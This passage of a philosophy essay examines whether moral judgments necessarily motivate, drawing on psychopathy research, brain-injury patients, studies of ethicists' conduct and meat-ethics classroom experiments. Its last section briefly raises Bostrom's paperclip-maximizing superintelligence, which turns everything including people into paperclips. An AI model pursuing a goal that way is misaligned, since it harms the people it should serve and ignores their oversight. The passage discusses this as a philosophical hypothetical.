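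The weak point is the claim that moral intuitions motivate. A philosopher who has read many stories about runaway trams may find it obvious that pushing a man in front of one is wrong, and yet feel nothing. Kauppinen says that either she has an emotion too calm to notice, or she has no intuition, only an inclination to believe that comes from earlier feelings. The first answer again appeals to a faint motive. The second comes close to making internalism true of intuitions by definition, since it doesn't count a state as an intuition unless it moves her.

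His account of moral beliefs, which doesn't depend on that claim, has consequences for anyone who reaches a moral conclusion by argument. Suppose a student accepts a proof that she owes half her income to strangers, though nothing about keeping the money seems wrong to her. Kauppinen expects the conclusion to move her if she is rational and fully grasps it, or if she already wants to do whatever is right. Otherwise she may believe it all her life without giving any money.

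## What do psychopathy and brain injury show?

Patrick, the listless Anna and the widow are invented, so philosophers can still disagree about whether such people are possible. A real person who judged an act wrong and had no motivation to avoid it would refute simple internalism. The usual candidates are psychopaths and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the brain's frontal lobes. They are counterexamples only if they really make moral judgments and have no moral motivation, rather than just less than other people. Most research on psychopaths concerns only their judgments.

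### Cleckley's colour-blind patient

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which they score from long interviews and medical and legal records. The modern description owes most to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in 1941 compared one of his patients to a colour-blind man. The patient could repeat the words and say glibly that he understood, but goodness and evil could not move him.

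In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces how widely philosophers have accepted this view. Smith denies that psychopaths really make moral judgments, at least in the way other people do, and Prinz thinks they either lack moral concepts or have very different ones. If that is right, a psychopath's indifference is not evidence against internalism. Externalists can use him as a counterexample only if he understands what he is saying. Most of Nichols's students thought that a fictional psychopath did understand, but only experiments can show whether real psychopaths do.

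### Pyjamas in a restaurant

The best-known experiments use a test that psychologists first designed for children. The researcher describes something a child shouldn't do, such as talking in class without raising a hand, and asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three tend to say yes, but they tend to say that hitting another child would still be wrong. The rule about raising hands is *conventional*, because it depends on somebody's authority, whereas the rule against hitting is *moral*. People also tend to regard moral violations as more serious, to think they are wrong in other times and places, and to explain why they are wrong by pointing to the harm they do.

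In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths were significantly more likely than other people to fail to make this distinction. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) illustrates the finding with the examples of wearing pyjamas to a restaurant and hitting the waiter for no reason. Psychopaths typically judge the two acts equally forbidden.

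Blair's explanation was that psychopaths lack empathy. Someone who doesn't respond to a victim's distress won't see it as a reason not to hit people even if a teacher allows it, so he will treat the rule against hitting like any other rule. In a later experiment, Blair and his colleagues showed pictures to psychopathic men and measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates emotional arousal. The men responded less than others to crying faces but normally to threatening pictures, such as a coiled snake.

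But Blair's psychopaths made the opposite mistake to the one his explanation predicts. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) points out that people who saw every rule as a mere convention should say that hitting is fine if the teacher permits it. Blair's participants instead tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. Blair suggested that they wanted to appear reformed and improve their chances of release. That may well be right, but if so, their answers are poor evidence of what they thought. Other writers have taken the same answers to show that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

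Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to look good. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group of healthy people outside prison. Participants were told in advance that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules and had to say which ones, so they could no longer call every act wrong. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, although IQ and some components of the score did. The researchers concluded that the data were insufficient to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

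Levy objects that the new task asked a different question. Blair had asked participants whether an act was wrong, whereas Aharoni and his colleagues asked whether normal people would think so. An anthropologist can answer such questions about a society whose morality she rejects. Aharoni's team also made the task easier by telling participants that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category, since a clever person could work out the pattern. The emotional component of psychopathy was also associated with worse performance, as Blair would have expected.

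This objection seems right, so the later experiment doesn't show that psychopaths believe what they say about right and wrong. But the objection doesn't strengthen the earlier result, which came from a small sample and which later researchers have only partly replicated. In one later study, young people with many psychopathic traits could tell moral from conventional violations, but couldn't reliably do so by considering whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it.

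Levy himself thinks that many psychopaths have learned how other people use moral words without believing the judgments they voice. He predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them if they had nothing to gain by impressing anyone and researchers asked the right questions. That would make them unlike Patrick, who readily agrees that he is obliged to help. Levy points out that an externalist could accept this argument, because it concerns what psychopaths believe in the ordinary sense and doesn't rely on internalism.

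He also doubts that the test identifies moral judgments. Boxers may permit their opponents to punch them, though the rule against punching people is plainly moral. Pinching someone hurts, yet it is probably less seriously wrong than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Some religious believers think that cruelty is wrong only because God forbids it. They might say that cruelty would be permissible if God allowed it, but nobody would conclude that they had never made a moral judgment. So even if psychopaths do fail the test, they may still make moral judgments.

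### Would you push him?

Cima and her colleagues used moral dilemmas instead. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 stories in which harming somebody would bring about a greater good. In seven, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other 14, it was personal, such as pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups said yes to the impersonal harms more often than to the personal ones. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on either kind of dilemma and concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

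Externalists would like this conclusion, but the experiment supports it only modestly. The study had 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a real difference. They answered yes more often than the other groups in eight of the 11 stories where the harm would benefit other people, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that each story ended with the question "Would you X?", which is about what the participant would do. Someone who doesn't care about right and wrong might well say that he would do something he judged wrong, so his answer isn't a reliable guide to his judgment. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked French university students about choice and judgment separately. Students with many psychopathic traits differed from the others in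 what they would choose but not in what they judged. This is better evidence for a gap between judgment and motivation, though the participants were students rather than diagnosed psychopaths.

Cima and her colleagues also didn't measure moral motivation to test the "don't care" part of their conclusion. They knew the psychopaths had committed serious crimes. They also found that the psychopaths, unlike the other two groups, had no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a standard stress test. But a man can commit a crime despite having some motive not to, and the offenders who weren't psychopaths had committed serious crimes too. The stress test shows that the psychopaths were unusually calm under pressure, but not that they were indifferent to what they judged wrong.

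### What the studies show together

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas like Cima's, and others used tests based on the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that people progress from reasoning about punishment and self-interest to reasoning about universal principles. In his best-known story, a man called Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Participants rank the considerations that bear on his decision, and their score depends on how much weight they give to general principles, whichever decision they favour.

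Psychopathy had a weighted correlation of .16 with abnormal decisions in the dilemmas and .10 with abnormal reasoning. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounts for under 3 percent of the variation between people in their decisions and 1 percent in their reasoning. Marshall and her colleagues consider this modest support at best for the common belief that psychopaths fail to understand moral principles.

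These numbers count against the view that psychopaths lack moral understanding, but they bear on internalism only indirectly. In the dilemmas, utilitarian answers counted as "abnormal", so a convinced utilitarian would also have scored as abnormal. The Kohlberg tests measure which reasons people consider important. A person could put self-interest first and still sincerely think stealing wrong, or choose all the high-minded reasons without believing any of them.

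Small average correlations might also hide larger ones that cancel out. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, the four components of the checklist relate to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which could explain why earlier studies disagreed. If so, a total score is a poor measure, which affects both Aharoni's result and the meta-analysis.

Alternatively, standard dilemmas may miss the judgments that psychopaths find difficult. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that these dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling for the victim. It found that psychopathy did affect people's judgments when they were asked separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress.

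A study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* comes closest to testing Hare's idea of inverted-commas judgments. The researchers asked some American participants whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would find it acceptable. If people high in psychopathy misunderstood what society approves of, their answers should be equally unusual in both groups. If they understood it but had different standards, only their personal answers should be unusual. The results suggested that both misunderstanding and different standards play a part. Someone who knows the usual standards but rejects some of them is not an amoralist, because he doesn't himself accept the judgments that fail to move him.

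Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, argues that many of the correct verdicts psychopaths give are strategic statements based on their knowledge of social norms. He thinks we should infer what psychopaths really judge mainly from how they typically behave. But using this method to settle the dispute over internalism comes close to assuming that internalism is true, because the more we infer people's judgments from their conduct, the less likely we are to find anyone whose conduct doesn't match their judgments.

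Sackris takes the failure to find a clear deficit as a sign that no specifically moral deficit exists. Describing psychopaths as impaired only in moral judgment assumes that there is a separate capacity for moral judgment, but he argues that people use a general capacity for judgment on moral and other questions alike. He adds that brain imaging has produced no agreement about where a moral deficit might lie. Researchers have pointed to the amygdala, which is involved in processing emotion, as well as several parts of the frontal lobe and the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. A 2022 analysis of 25 imaging studies found no reduced activity in the amygdala, although an earlier analysis that included 16 of the same publications had found a reduction.

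The imaging results are inconsistent, but Sackris's argument doesn't rule out a specifically moral impairment. A general capacity for judgment can fail on one subject when a person lacks the information that subject requires. A man who loses his sense of smell becomes a poor judge of wine, though no part of the brain is reserved for judging wine. If moral judgment relies more than other kinds on responding to people's distress, weak responses to distress could impair it in the same way.

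In *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Larsen (2020) thinks researchers have looked for too large an effect. They have tended to assume that psychopaths have no emotions and should therefore be completely unable to make moral judgments. Blair's own research suggests only that psychopaths feel less of some emotions, such as fear. Larsen proposes that their moral judgments likewise differ from other people's in degree.

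If Larsen is right about their emotions, psychopaths are also weak evidence that anyone can judge an act wrong without being moved at all. Someone who feels a little guilt may have a little motivation to avoid what they think is wrong, and that is all simple internalism requires. In *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people judged how wrong various everyday acts were, and their answers had no significant association with their psychopathic traits. The researchers were checking that an earlier result concerned the guilt people expected to feel and not how wrong they thought the acts were. So it is quite possible for people to judge much as others do while caring less, but the existing studies of psychopaths do not establish that any of them lacks all concern.

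### Roskies's patients

Adina Roskies thinks people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are a better example. One, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation*, was Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators studied many later patients. Most keep their intelligence but make disastrous decisions and behave badly towards other people, a condition known as "acquired sociopathy". Like the widow, and unlike psychopaths, those injured as adults grew up with ordinary moral feelings and had learned right from wrong before the injury.

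In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Roskies argues against simple internalism in four steps:

1. The patients make moral judgments. They understand moral words, reason about moral questions as well as other people do, and give the same answers.
2. When healthy people encounter emotionally charged situations, their skin briefly conducts electricity better. In these patients, this response is missing.
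3. The missing response, together with the patients' conduct, indicates that their judgments don't motivate them.
4. So a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated to act on it, and simple internalism is false.

Roskies calls the patients "walking counterexamples" to internalism. An internalist could avoid this objection by weakening the claim, for instance by saying that moral judgments motivate only people whose brains are working normally. But she argues that internalists face a dilemma, because their view is either false or too weak to be philosophically interesting.

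The dilemma leaves out restricted principles that still have some content, such as Smith's. He defines irrationality as a clash between a person's desires and her view of what she would rationally want. The patients plausibly have this sort of clash in non-moral matters too, since they also manage their own affairs badly. Karolina Jasser asks whether what they lack is really *moral* motivation. If someone's judgment that he should save his money moves him as little as his judgment that he should keep a promise, he has a general problem acting on his own judgments. An internalist of Smith's kind can say so without making the principle trivial. Roskies's argument, if it works, refutes simple internalism but not Smith's version.

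In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), she also proposes an explanation of what has gone wrong in the brain. The ventromedial cortex normally connects moral thinking to the systems that produce emotion and motivation. People need this region to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them. She compares damage to the hippocampus, which stops patients from forming new memories but leaves them able to remember their earlier lives. Her account also explains why people who suffer ventromedial damage in early childhood don't acquire moral concepts. On this view, moral belief motivates us through a connection that our brains happen to have and that an injury can break.

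### Do the patients believe what they say?

Michael Cholbi agrees with Roskies that the patients reason well about morality, understand moral concepts, aren't using moral words in inverted commas, and aren't moved by their judgments. But he doubts that they have moral *beliefs*. Someone can reason competently from a claim she doesn't accept, as when an atheist works out what follows if God exists. The patients might similarly know that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that either is wrong.

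Roskies replies that this doesn't explain how patients answer a direct question. A patient who is asked whether it is wrong to sell human beings says yes, like anyone else. He can't infer that answer from a conditional unless he also accepts that enslaving people is wrong. Cholbi might say that the patient only *supposes* this, but would then have to explain why a brain injury would turn a lifetime's beliefs into suppositions with the same content. This seems to me the strongest part of Roskies's reply. She is less persuasive when she argues that anyone who understands moral concepts must have some moral knowledge, and so some moral beliefs. An atheist can understand what a sin is and believe that there are none.

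Cholbi also argues that if the patients can't justifiably attribute moral beliefs to others, we should hesitate to trust them when they attribute such beliefs to themselves. Studies suggest that they have trouble interpreting other people, and he thinks we use the same abilities to work out what we ourselves believe.

But the test the patients did badly on asks about social blunders, so it requires working out how an awkward remark would make someone feel. The same patients had no difficulty with the standard test of whether people understand belief, which requires recognizing that someone else has a false belief. This is evidence that they misread other people's feelings, which doesn't imply that they are wrong about their own moral opinions. Roskies also observes that philosophers and scientists rely on the patients' own reports to establish that the patients have lost emotions. It would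 be strange to trust those reports and dismiss what the patients say they believe.

Cholbi's remaining argument is that talk is only one kind of evidence of what someone believes. We attribute beliefs to animals from their behaviour alone, and a person who believes something characteristically acts and feels accordingly. The patients' words suggest that they have moral beliefs, but their conduct and feelings suggest that they don't. Roskies answers that if "characteristically" means "always", Cholbi has assumed internalism, and if it means "usually", the patients may be the exceptions. Roskies is right about this, but Cholbi can still say that unusual behaviour counts against attributing a belief without ruling it out. The question is then which evidence deserves more weight. Roskies has a reason to prefer the patients' words, since nothing known about this injury suggests that it erases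 what people knew before.

There is some evidence that ventromedial damage alters a few of the patients' moral judgments. Cima and her colleagues cite two studies from 2007 in which these patients judged most dilemmas as other people do but were more willing to endorse harming someone directly for the sake of a greater good. So Roskies's claim that the patients give normal answers needs an exception, but the exception wouldn't help an internalist much, because a patient who approves of pushing a man off a footbridge to save others may still think it wrong to lie to his wife.

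### What does a dry palm prove?

The inference from the missing skin response to missing motivation is much shakier. One of the objections Roskies lists, from Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, is that the patients are motivated. Yang (2019) also objects that skin conductance doesn't measure motivation. A change in skin conductance is a sign of arousal, and many motives involve very little arousal. A woman who returns a library book because she thinks she ought to is motivated to return it, though her palms will probably stay dry. A patient whose emotional responses are generally weak might have moral motives that involve just as little arousal.

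Yang also maintains that scientific experiments cannot directly refute a claim about moral judgment and motivation, because inquiry into norms concerns ideals. That seems too strong, since a well-established counterexample would count against simple internalism however scientists found it.

Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that the evidence doesn't show that the patients are entirely unmotivated by their judgments about what they ought to do. She thinks it suggests that they form weaker judgments than other people when deciding how to act. These judgments motivate them less strongly than their desires for larger and more immediate rewards. For example, a patient might think he should keep this month's money for the rent, then spend it on a motorbike. On Roskies's account, his judgment about the rent did nothing to hold him back, while Leary would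 say it held him back a little, but too weakly for the effect to show.

Leary's explanation has the advantage of covering the patients' bad decisions about money and work as well as their treatment of other people. It also highlights a difference between the judgments that experimenters ask about and the ones internalism concerns. "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" is a general question, and a patient who answers it is not deciding whether to sell anyone. Internalists hold that a person is moved by judging that she herself ought to do something. A patient might answer general questions perfectly but, when faced with a creditor or an angry wife, never reach a firm conclusion about what he ought to do now. His failure to act would then be no evidence that someone can make such a judgment without being moved by it.

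Roskies can reply that people who retain their moral principles and their ability to reason should be able to apply those principles to themselves, and they probably often do. But to refute simple internalism, she needs at least one occasion on which a patient judged that he ought to do something and had no motive to do it. The evidence she cites does not isolate such an occasion, because it is about as consistent with a very weak motive as with none.

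### Who decides what counts as a moral judgment?

Arguments about real people can beg the question, as arguments about Patrick can. Victor Kumar, whom Sackris cites for the view that psychopaths make only "proto" moral judgments, complains that both sides rely on their own theory to decide who is making a moral judgment. He proposes treating moral judgment as a natural kind, a category like water or gold whose nature we learn by investigation. We could then look for what distinguishes moral judgments from other judgments without deciding in advance whether they must motivate.

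Kumar's criterion for moral judgment comes from research on the moral/conventional distinction. People who think of an act as morally wrong typically regard it as serious, as wrong in other places too, and as wrong whatever the authorities say. The criterion doesn't mention motivation, so applying it assumes neither internalism nor externalism. Kumar thinks it shows that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent. He concludes that they are not counterexamples to internalism, but that they don't support it either, because internalism cannot explain the impairment. One possible explanation is Blair's hypothesis that people who barely respond to others' distress have trouble learning what is special about moral rules.

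Kumar also rejects the idea that stronger moral judgments generally bring stronger motivation. Two people may be equally convinced that secret government surveillance is wrong, even though one is an activist and the other does nothing about it. If Kumar is right, a patient's weak motivation is not good evidence that his judgment is weak, which makes Leary's explanation harder to establish.

Using a neutral criterion is better than arguing from the desired conclusion, but Kumar's depends on a test whose results for psychopaths are disputed. If Levy is right about boxers and religious believers, the test also doesn't mark the boundary of moral judgment very well. Someone who fails it may lack moral concepts, but passing shows only that she has them, and she might have them without accepting a particular moral judgment.

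On this criterion, ventromedial patients do better than psychopaths. Roskies reports that they still seem to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, though the study she cites concerned a single patient. It is harder to find out whether they have any moral motivation left. Researchers could test this by giving them Anna's choice between the two phones, with a real donation at stake, and repeating it with other pairs of goods. If a patient said each time that it would be wrong of him not to choose the one with the donation, but chose it only about half the time, an internalist would find that much harder to explain than a missing skin response.

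## Do people act on moral conclusions they have been argued into?

Healthy people also agree that they ought to do something and then don't do it, as philosophy teachers often see. In a 1972 essay, Peter Singer imagines someone walking past a small child drowning in a shallow pond. She ought to rescue the child even if it ruins her clothes, since a life matters far more than clothes. Singer argues that people in rich countries ought to give to famine relief for the same reason. Someone who buys a $5 latte every day could drink 25-cent coffee instead and send the difference to people who are starving.

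In *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, Sackris (2021) reports that many of his students accept the conclusion of Singer's essay on famine relief, but very few change how they live. They could donate from their phones straight after class, but when he asks at the next meeting whether anyone has given up a latte for famine relief, they all say no. He thinks the same students would go to more trouble than donating requires to return a textbook a classmate had left behind.

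These students are in much the same position as Smith's man on the sofa, but teachers of Singer's essay have learned not to expect them to give. It may matter that no one comes to the classroom to collect donations. If it does, then we expect the man to give partly because of the collector and partly because of his judgment.

### How each side reads the students

Sackris considers how an internalist could explain students who seem to accept that they ought to give but are not moved to do so. The students might be practically irrational. Sackris objects that nearly everyone would then be irrational, but this is not a strong objection to Smith, since the mismatch between judgment and motivation that Smith calls irrational could be very common. Or the students might not really have judged that they ought to give. Sackris answers that if we doubted our students' ability to make moral judgments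 in class, we should stop teaching ethics.

But his own description partly supports a milder version of this doubt. Some of his students would jail a person who walked past the drowning child. They say that people ought to help famine victims, but they rarely call failing to help a serious wrong. So they may have accepted something weaker than Singer's conclusion, perhaps because they suspected a flaw in his argument that they couldn't find.

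The last of the internalist's three options is to say that the students have a motive too weak to make them act. Sackris finds this option the most plausible but sees no way to show that it is true. He quotes Elinor Mason, who calls the view "weakest internalism" and thinks that the oddness of someone who makes a moral judgment without being moved by it is not enough reason to prefer the view to externalism.

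Sackris is also dissatisfied with the explanations available to externalists. The students squirm when he lists the frivolous things they spend money on, so they aren't amoralists, and it seems far-fetched to blame their upbringing. But externalists don't need either explanation, because people have many motives to save a child drowning in front of them that they don't have to relieve a famine. They feel pity and alarm, and anyone watching would despise them for walking on. The case doesn't refute internalism, but externalists can explain it better than Sackris allows.

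Sackris suggests that moral judgments are not all one kind of thing, so some may always motivate and others may not. He notices that the amoralists in externalists' examples, like Patrick, are unmoved by distant strangers or abstract principles. Nobody uses an example like Bob, a professor of moral philosophy who judges that he ought to save his neighbour's child from a pond but keeps walking to avoid being late for his lecture. Sackris thinks almost nobody would find Bob believable. The phone study suggests that people are less sure, since more than a third of participants still said that Anna believed it was wrong when she shot the hiker.

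### What ethics professors say and do

Sackris relies on a teacher's impressions of his own classes. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed people who think about moral arguments for a living. In 2009 they sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states and got 573 replies, from 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers who worked on other subjects and 167 professors in other departments. The professors first rated various acts on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", and then reported what they did themselves.

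| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60 | 45 | 19 |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37 | 33 | 45 |
| Report never eating it | 27 | 20 | 13 |
| Rate it as bad not to have an organ-donor mark on one's driving licence | 60 | 56 | 42 |
| Have the mark | 68 | 65 | 69 |
| Rate giving blood as good | 84 | 80 | 72 |
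| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| Rate giving a tenth of one's income to charity as good | 89 | 85 | 73 |
| Average share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in what the two groups had eaten the night before was small enough to be due to chance. Twice as many ethicists as other professors said they never ate meat, so some of them probably do live by their opinion. Ethicists also had stricter views on organ and blood donation than the other professors, but behaved almost identically.

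Professors' moral opinions were related to their conduct on some issues. Among all the professors who rated eating meat as bad, 27 percent had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47 percent of the rest. None of the twelve who gave it the worst possible rating had eaten it. But the researchers also sent professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students, and those who thought it bad to ignore such emails answered 63 percent of them, compared with 61 percent for the rest. Across all the issues, the correlation between ratings and behaviour was only about .2, and it was no higher for ethicists than for anyone else.

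Part of this gap may come from how the question was worded. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked how good or bad an act was, whereas internalism concerns what a person judges she *ought* to do. Ethicists rated eating meat 4.0 on average, where 5 was neutral and 3 was "somewhat morally bad". Someone who thinks eating meat is slightly bad hasn't necessarily concluded that she ought not to do it. But the survey also asked what share of income a typical professor *should* give to charity, and there a gap remained. Excluding answers of zero, ethicists said 5.9 percent on average, while those who donated reported giving 3.7 percent. The correlation between people's answers and their own giving was also weaker among ethicists (.33) than among professors outside philosophy (.62).

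*The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) combined 17 measures, including voting, paying conference fees and leaving rubbish behind in meeting rooms. With each measure weighted equally, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1 percent of the time and the comparison groups 31.0 percent. Ethics books were even somewhat more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. When other researchers repeated an earlier questionnaire with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was the exception, as the ethicists had stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it.

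Schwitzgebel and Rust suggest that ethicists may discover moral truths that then make no difference to their conduct. Another explanation is that people adjust their opinions to fit what they already do. This would fit the finding that ethicists voted about as often as other professors but held opinions about voting that more closely matched their habits. Or ethicists may have behaved worse than average to begin with, and moral reasoning brought them up to the average. A survey can't show which explanation is right, because professors choose their fields rather than being randomly assigned to them.

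### What students buy for lunch

Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013) reviewed the few existing studies of students' honesty and charitable donations, which suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran what they believe was the first controlled experiment on whether ordinary philosophy teaching affects conduct outside the classroom, reported in a 2020 paper with the same title. Singer and Cokelet predicted that students who studied the ethics of eating meat would buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

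The experiment included 1,143 students, after exclusions, from four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. Students in some discussion groups read an article by James Rachels against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and received a link to an optional film with footage from factory farms. Students in the other groups did the same with an article by Singer on giving to the poor. About a week later, 43 percent of the students assigned the meat article agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those assigned the charity article.

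The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude small snacks. In the meat group, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 percent before the class to 45 percent after it, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 percent. The researchers had also sent every student a $10 voucher for one restaurant. A third of the students used it, and in each group, 10 percent chose a meal without meat.

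The charity group was meant only for comparison, but its answers are relevant to Sackris's students. After reading Singer, students in the charity group were *less* likely than the other group to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. The researchers suggest that these students may have resented the challenge, or that the article may have made them realize how much they would have to give up. Nobody recorded whether they gave any money away.

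In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment with 730 students, all of whom studied the arguments about meat. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent. Receipts were available for only 113 of the students. Meat appeared in 30 percent of their purchases before the class and 23 percent afterwards, while the figure hardly changed for 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The teaching assistants in the first experiment's meat groups were all vegetarians and could have influenced students by their example. This time most were not, and their students cut down by about as much.

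About half the students in the second experiment watched the film in class. It had no detectable effect on their opinions, but their meat purchases fell from 30 to 21 percent, compared with 30 to 25 percent among those who only read and talked. With so few receipts, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the film made students more willing to act without convincing any more of them, as one would expect if people need feeling as well as moral conviction to act.

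In both experiments, students' opinions only weakly predicted what they would buy. In the first, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation between students. In the second, 35 percent of the larger purchases by students who thought factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, compared with 50 percent for the others. Among students who had agreed to eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month, 32 percent of larger purchases still contained meat.

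It is therefore unclear whether new moral judgments changed the students' shopping. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out, a student might already have thought that eating meat was wrong and only now have made a plan to order something else. Another might have been unconvinced by Rachels but found ham less appetizing after hearing about pigs, or gone along with classmates. The class clearly affected conduct, but this does not quite show that people act on moral conclusions they have been argued into.

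The effect may also wear off. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and others with 215 students in economics classes, some of whom learned about meat's effects on the climate and on health. Among those students, meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of lunches and dinners, then slowly returned to roughly their old level by the end of the academic year. The Riverside researchers did not see the effect fade, but most of their data covered only a few weeks.

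Students may have changed their eating habits when professors did not because a class can change what students think their friends are doing, while ethicists have long known how their colleagues eat. Any effect of philosophy on the professors may also have come earlier, when they were undergraduates.

### Why the gap doesn't refute internalism

Simple internalism allows for ordinary weakness of will, so a student can think it wrong to eat chicken and order it anyway. The view would also have been consistent with receipts showing that meat purchases had fallen to nothing or had not fallen at all. Externalism is consistent with any of these results too, because it doesn't limit how many people have the desires that make moral judgments effective, or how strong those desires are.

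So we could settle the philosophical dispute and still not know what students will eat after reading Rachels. To predict that, we would need to know how strongly moral judgments move people, which other motives compete with them, and why they move some people more than others. Philosophers have said little about why people differ in this way, but psychologists have proposed an answer.

### Being the kind of person who gives

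The psychologist Augusto Blasi thinks people act on their moral judgments when being moral is an important part of how they see themselves. On Vigani's (2016) account of his view in *Moral Judgments and Motivation*, people make some values part of their sense of who they are as they grow up. One woman may feel that she would be a different person without her compassion, while another gives morality little thought. When someone judges that an act is right, she often then judges that *she* has to do it to stay true to herself, which Blasi calls a judgment of responsibility. If a cashier gives her too much change and she thinks of herself as honest, keeping the money would force her to admit that she may not be.

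This plausibly explains how Singer's students behave. Most of them probably think of themselves as people who would pull a child out of a pond, but not as people who support strangers overseas, so they can agree with Singer and keep buying lattes without feeling they have betrayed themselves. Similarly, an ethicist may pride herself on reasoning carefully about animals but never have thought of herself as a vegetarian.

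Vigani reports encouraging but limited evidence. Anne Colby and William Damon studied adults with exceptional moral commitment and found that morality was much more central to their sense of themselves than it is for most people. They also said that doing right took little effort, because they felt they simply had to do it. Other researchers found that adolescents with outstanding moral records described themselves in moral terms more often than their peers did. But as Vigani acknowledges, these are correlations. People who have spent years helping others may come to see themselves as helpful as a result. And because the researchers chose people for their unusual conduct, we can learn little from their findings about how far a sense of self affects what ordinary people do.

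Vigani also uses Blasi's proposal to suggest that internalism holds for some moral judgments and externalism for others. A utilitarian in a seminar may conclude that it would be right to push the man off the footbridge, but she isn't facing that choice, so there is no reason to expect the conclusion to move her. Vigani argues that when a person judges what she ought to do in the situation she is actually in, this "here and now" judgment is a judgment of responsibility, which would explain why we think such judgments necessarily motivate. Other moral judgments may motivate only sometimes. This might also help to explain the receipts, since a student can sincerely agree on a questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, then queue for lunch the next day without asking herself what she ought to order.

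The difficulty is that people's ideas of themselves differ, as Vigani's own example of a used-car salesman shows. He is proud of being dishonest, so when he gets too much change, his idea of himself moves him to keep it. Suppose that, with the money in his hand, he also judges that he morally ought to give it back. That judgment is about what to do here and now, but nothing in his idea of himself would move him to act on it. Vigani could deny that the salesman really makes this judgment, but that reply is no more convincing here than when simple internalists give it about Patrick.

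Blasi's proposal therefore seems to fit externalism better. It attributes moral motivation to a wish to remain the person one takes oneself to be, rather than to the judgment itself, and people differ in how much morality enters into that wish. It also gives a reason to expect arguments to change people's opinions more than their conduct. Rachels can persuade a student in an afternoon that she ought to stop eating meat, but she may take much longer to start thinking of herself as someone who doesn't eat it.

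## Would a superintelligence that knew what is right do it?

A student who reads Rachels's argument already minds when animals suffer, cares what her friends think, and wants to think well of herself. An artificial intelligence might follow the argument better than she does without having any of these motives. This may not matter much if moral judgment motivates by itself, because a machine that discovered what is right would then gain some motivation to do it. But if externalists are right, the machine could make the same discovery and have no motivation to act on it.

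Philosophers usually discuss this with the example of a *superintelligence*, a machine that far outperforms humans in virtually every kind of thinking. In the best-known story, by Nick Bostrom, someone gives such a machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything on Earth, including people, into paperclips. Many readers feel that anything so intelligent would realize this was not worth doing.

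### The orthogonality thesis

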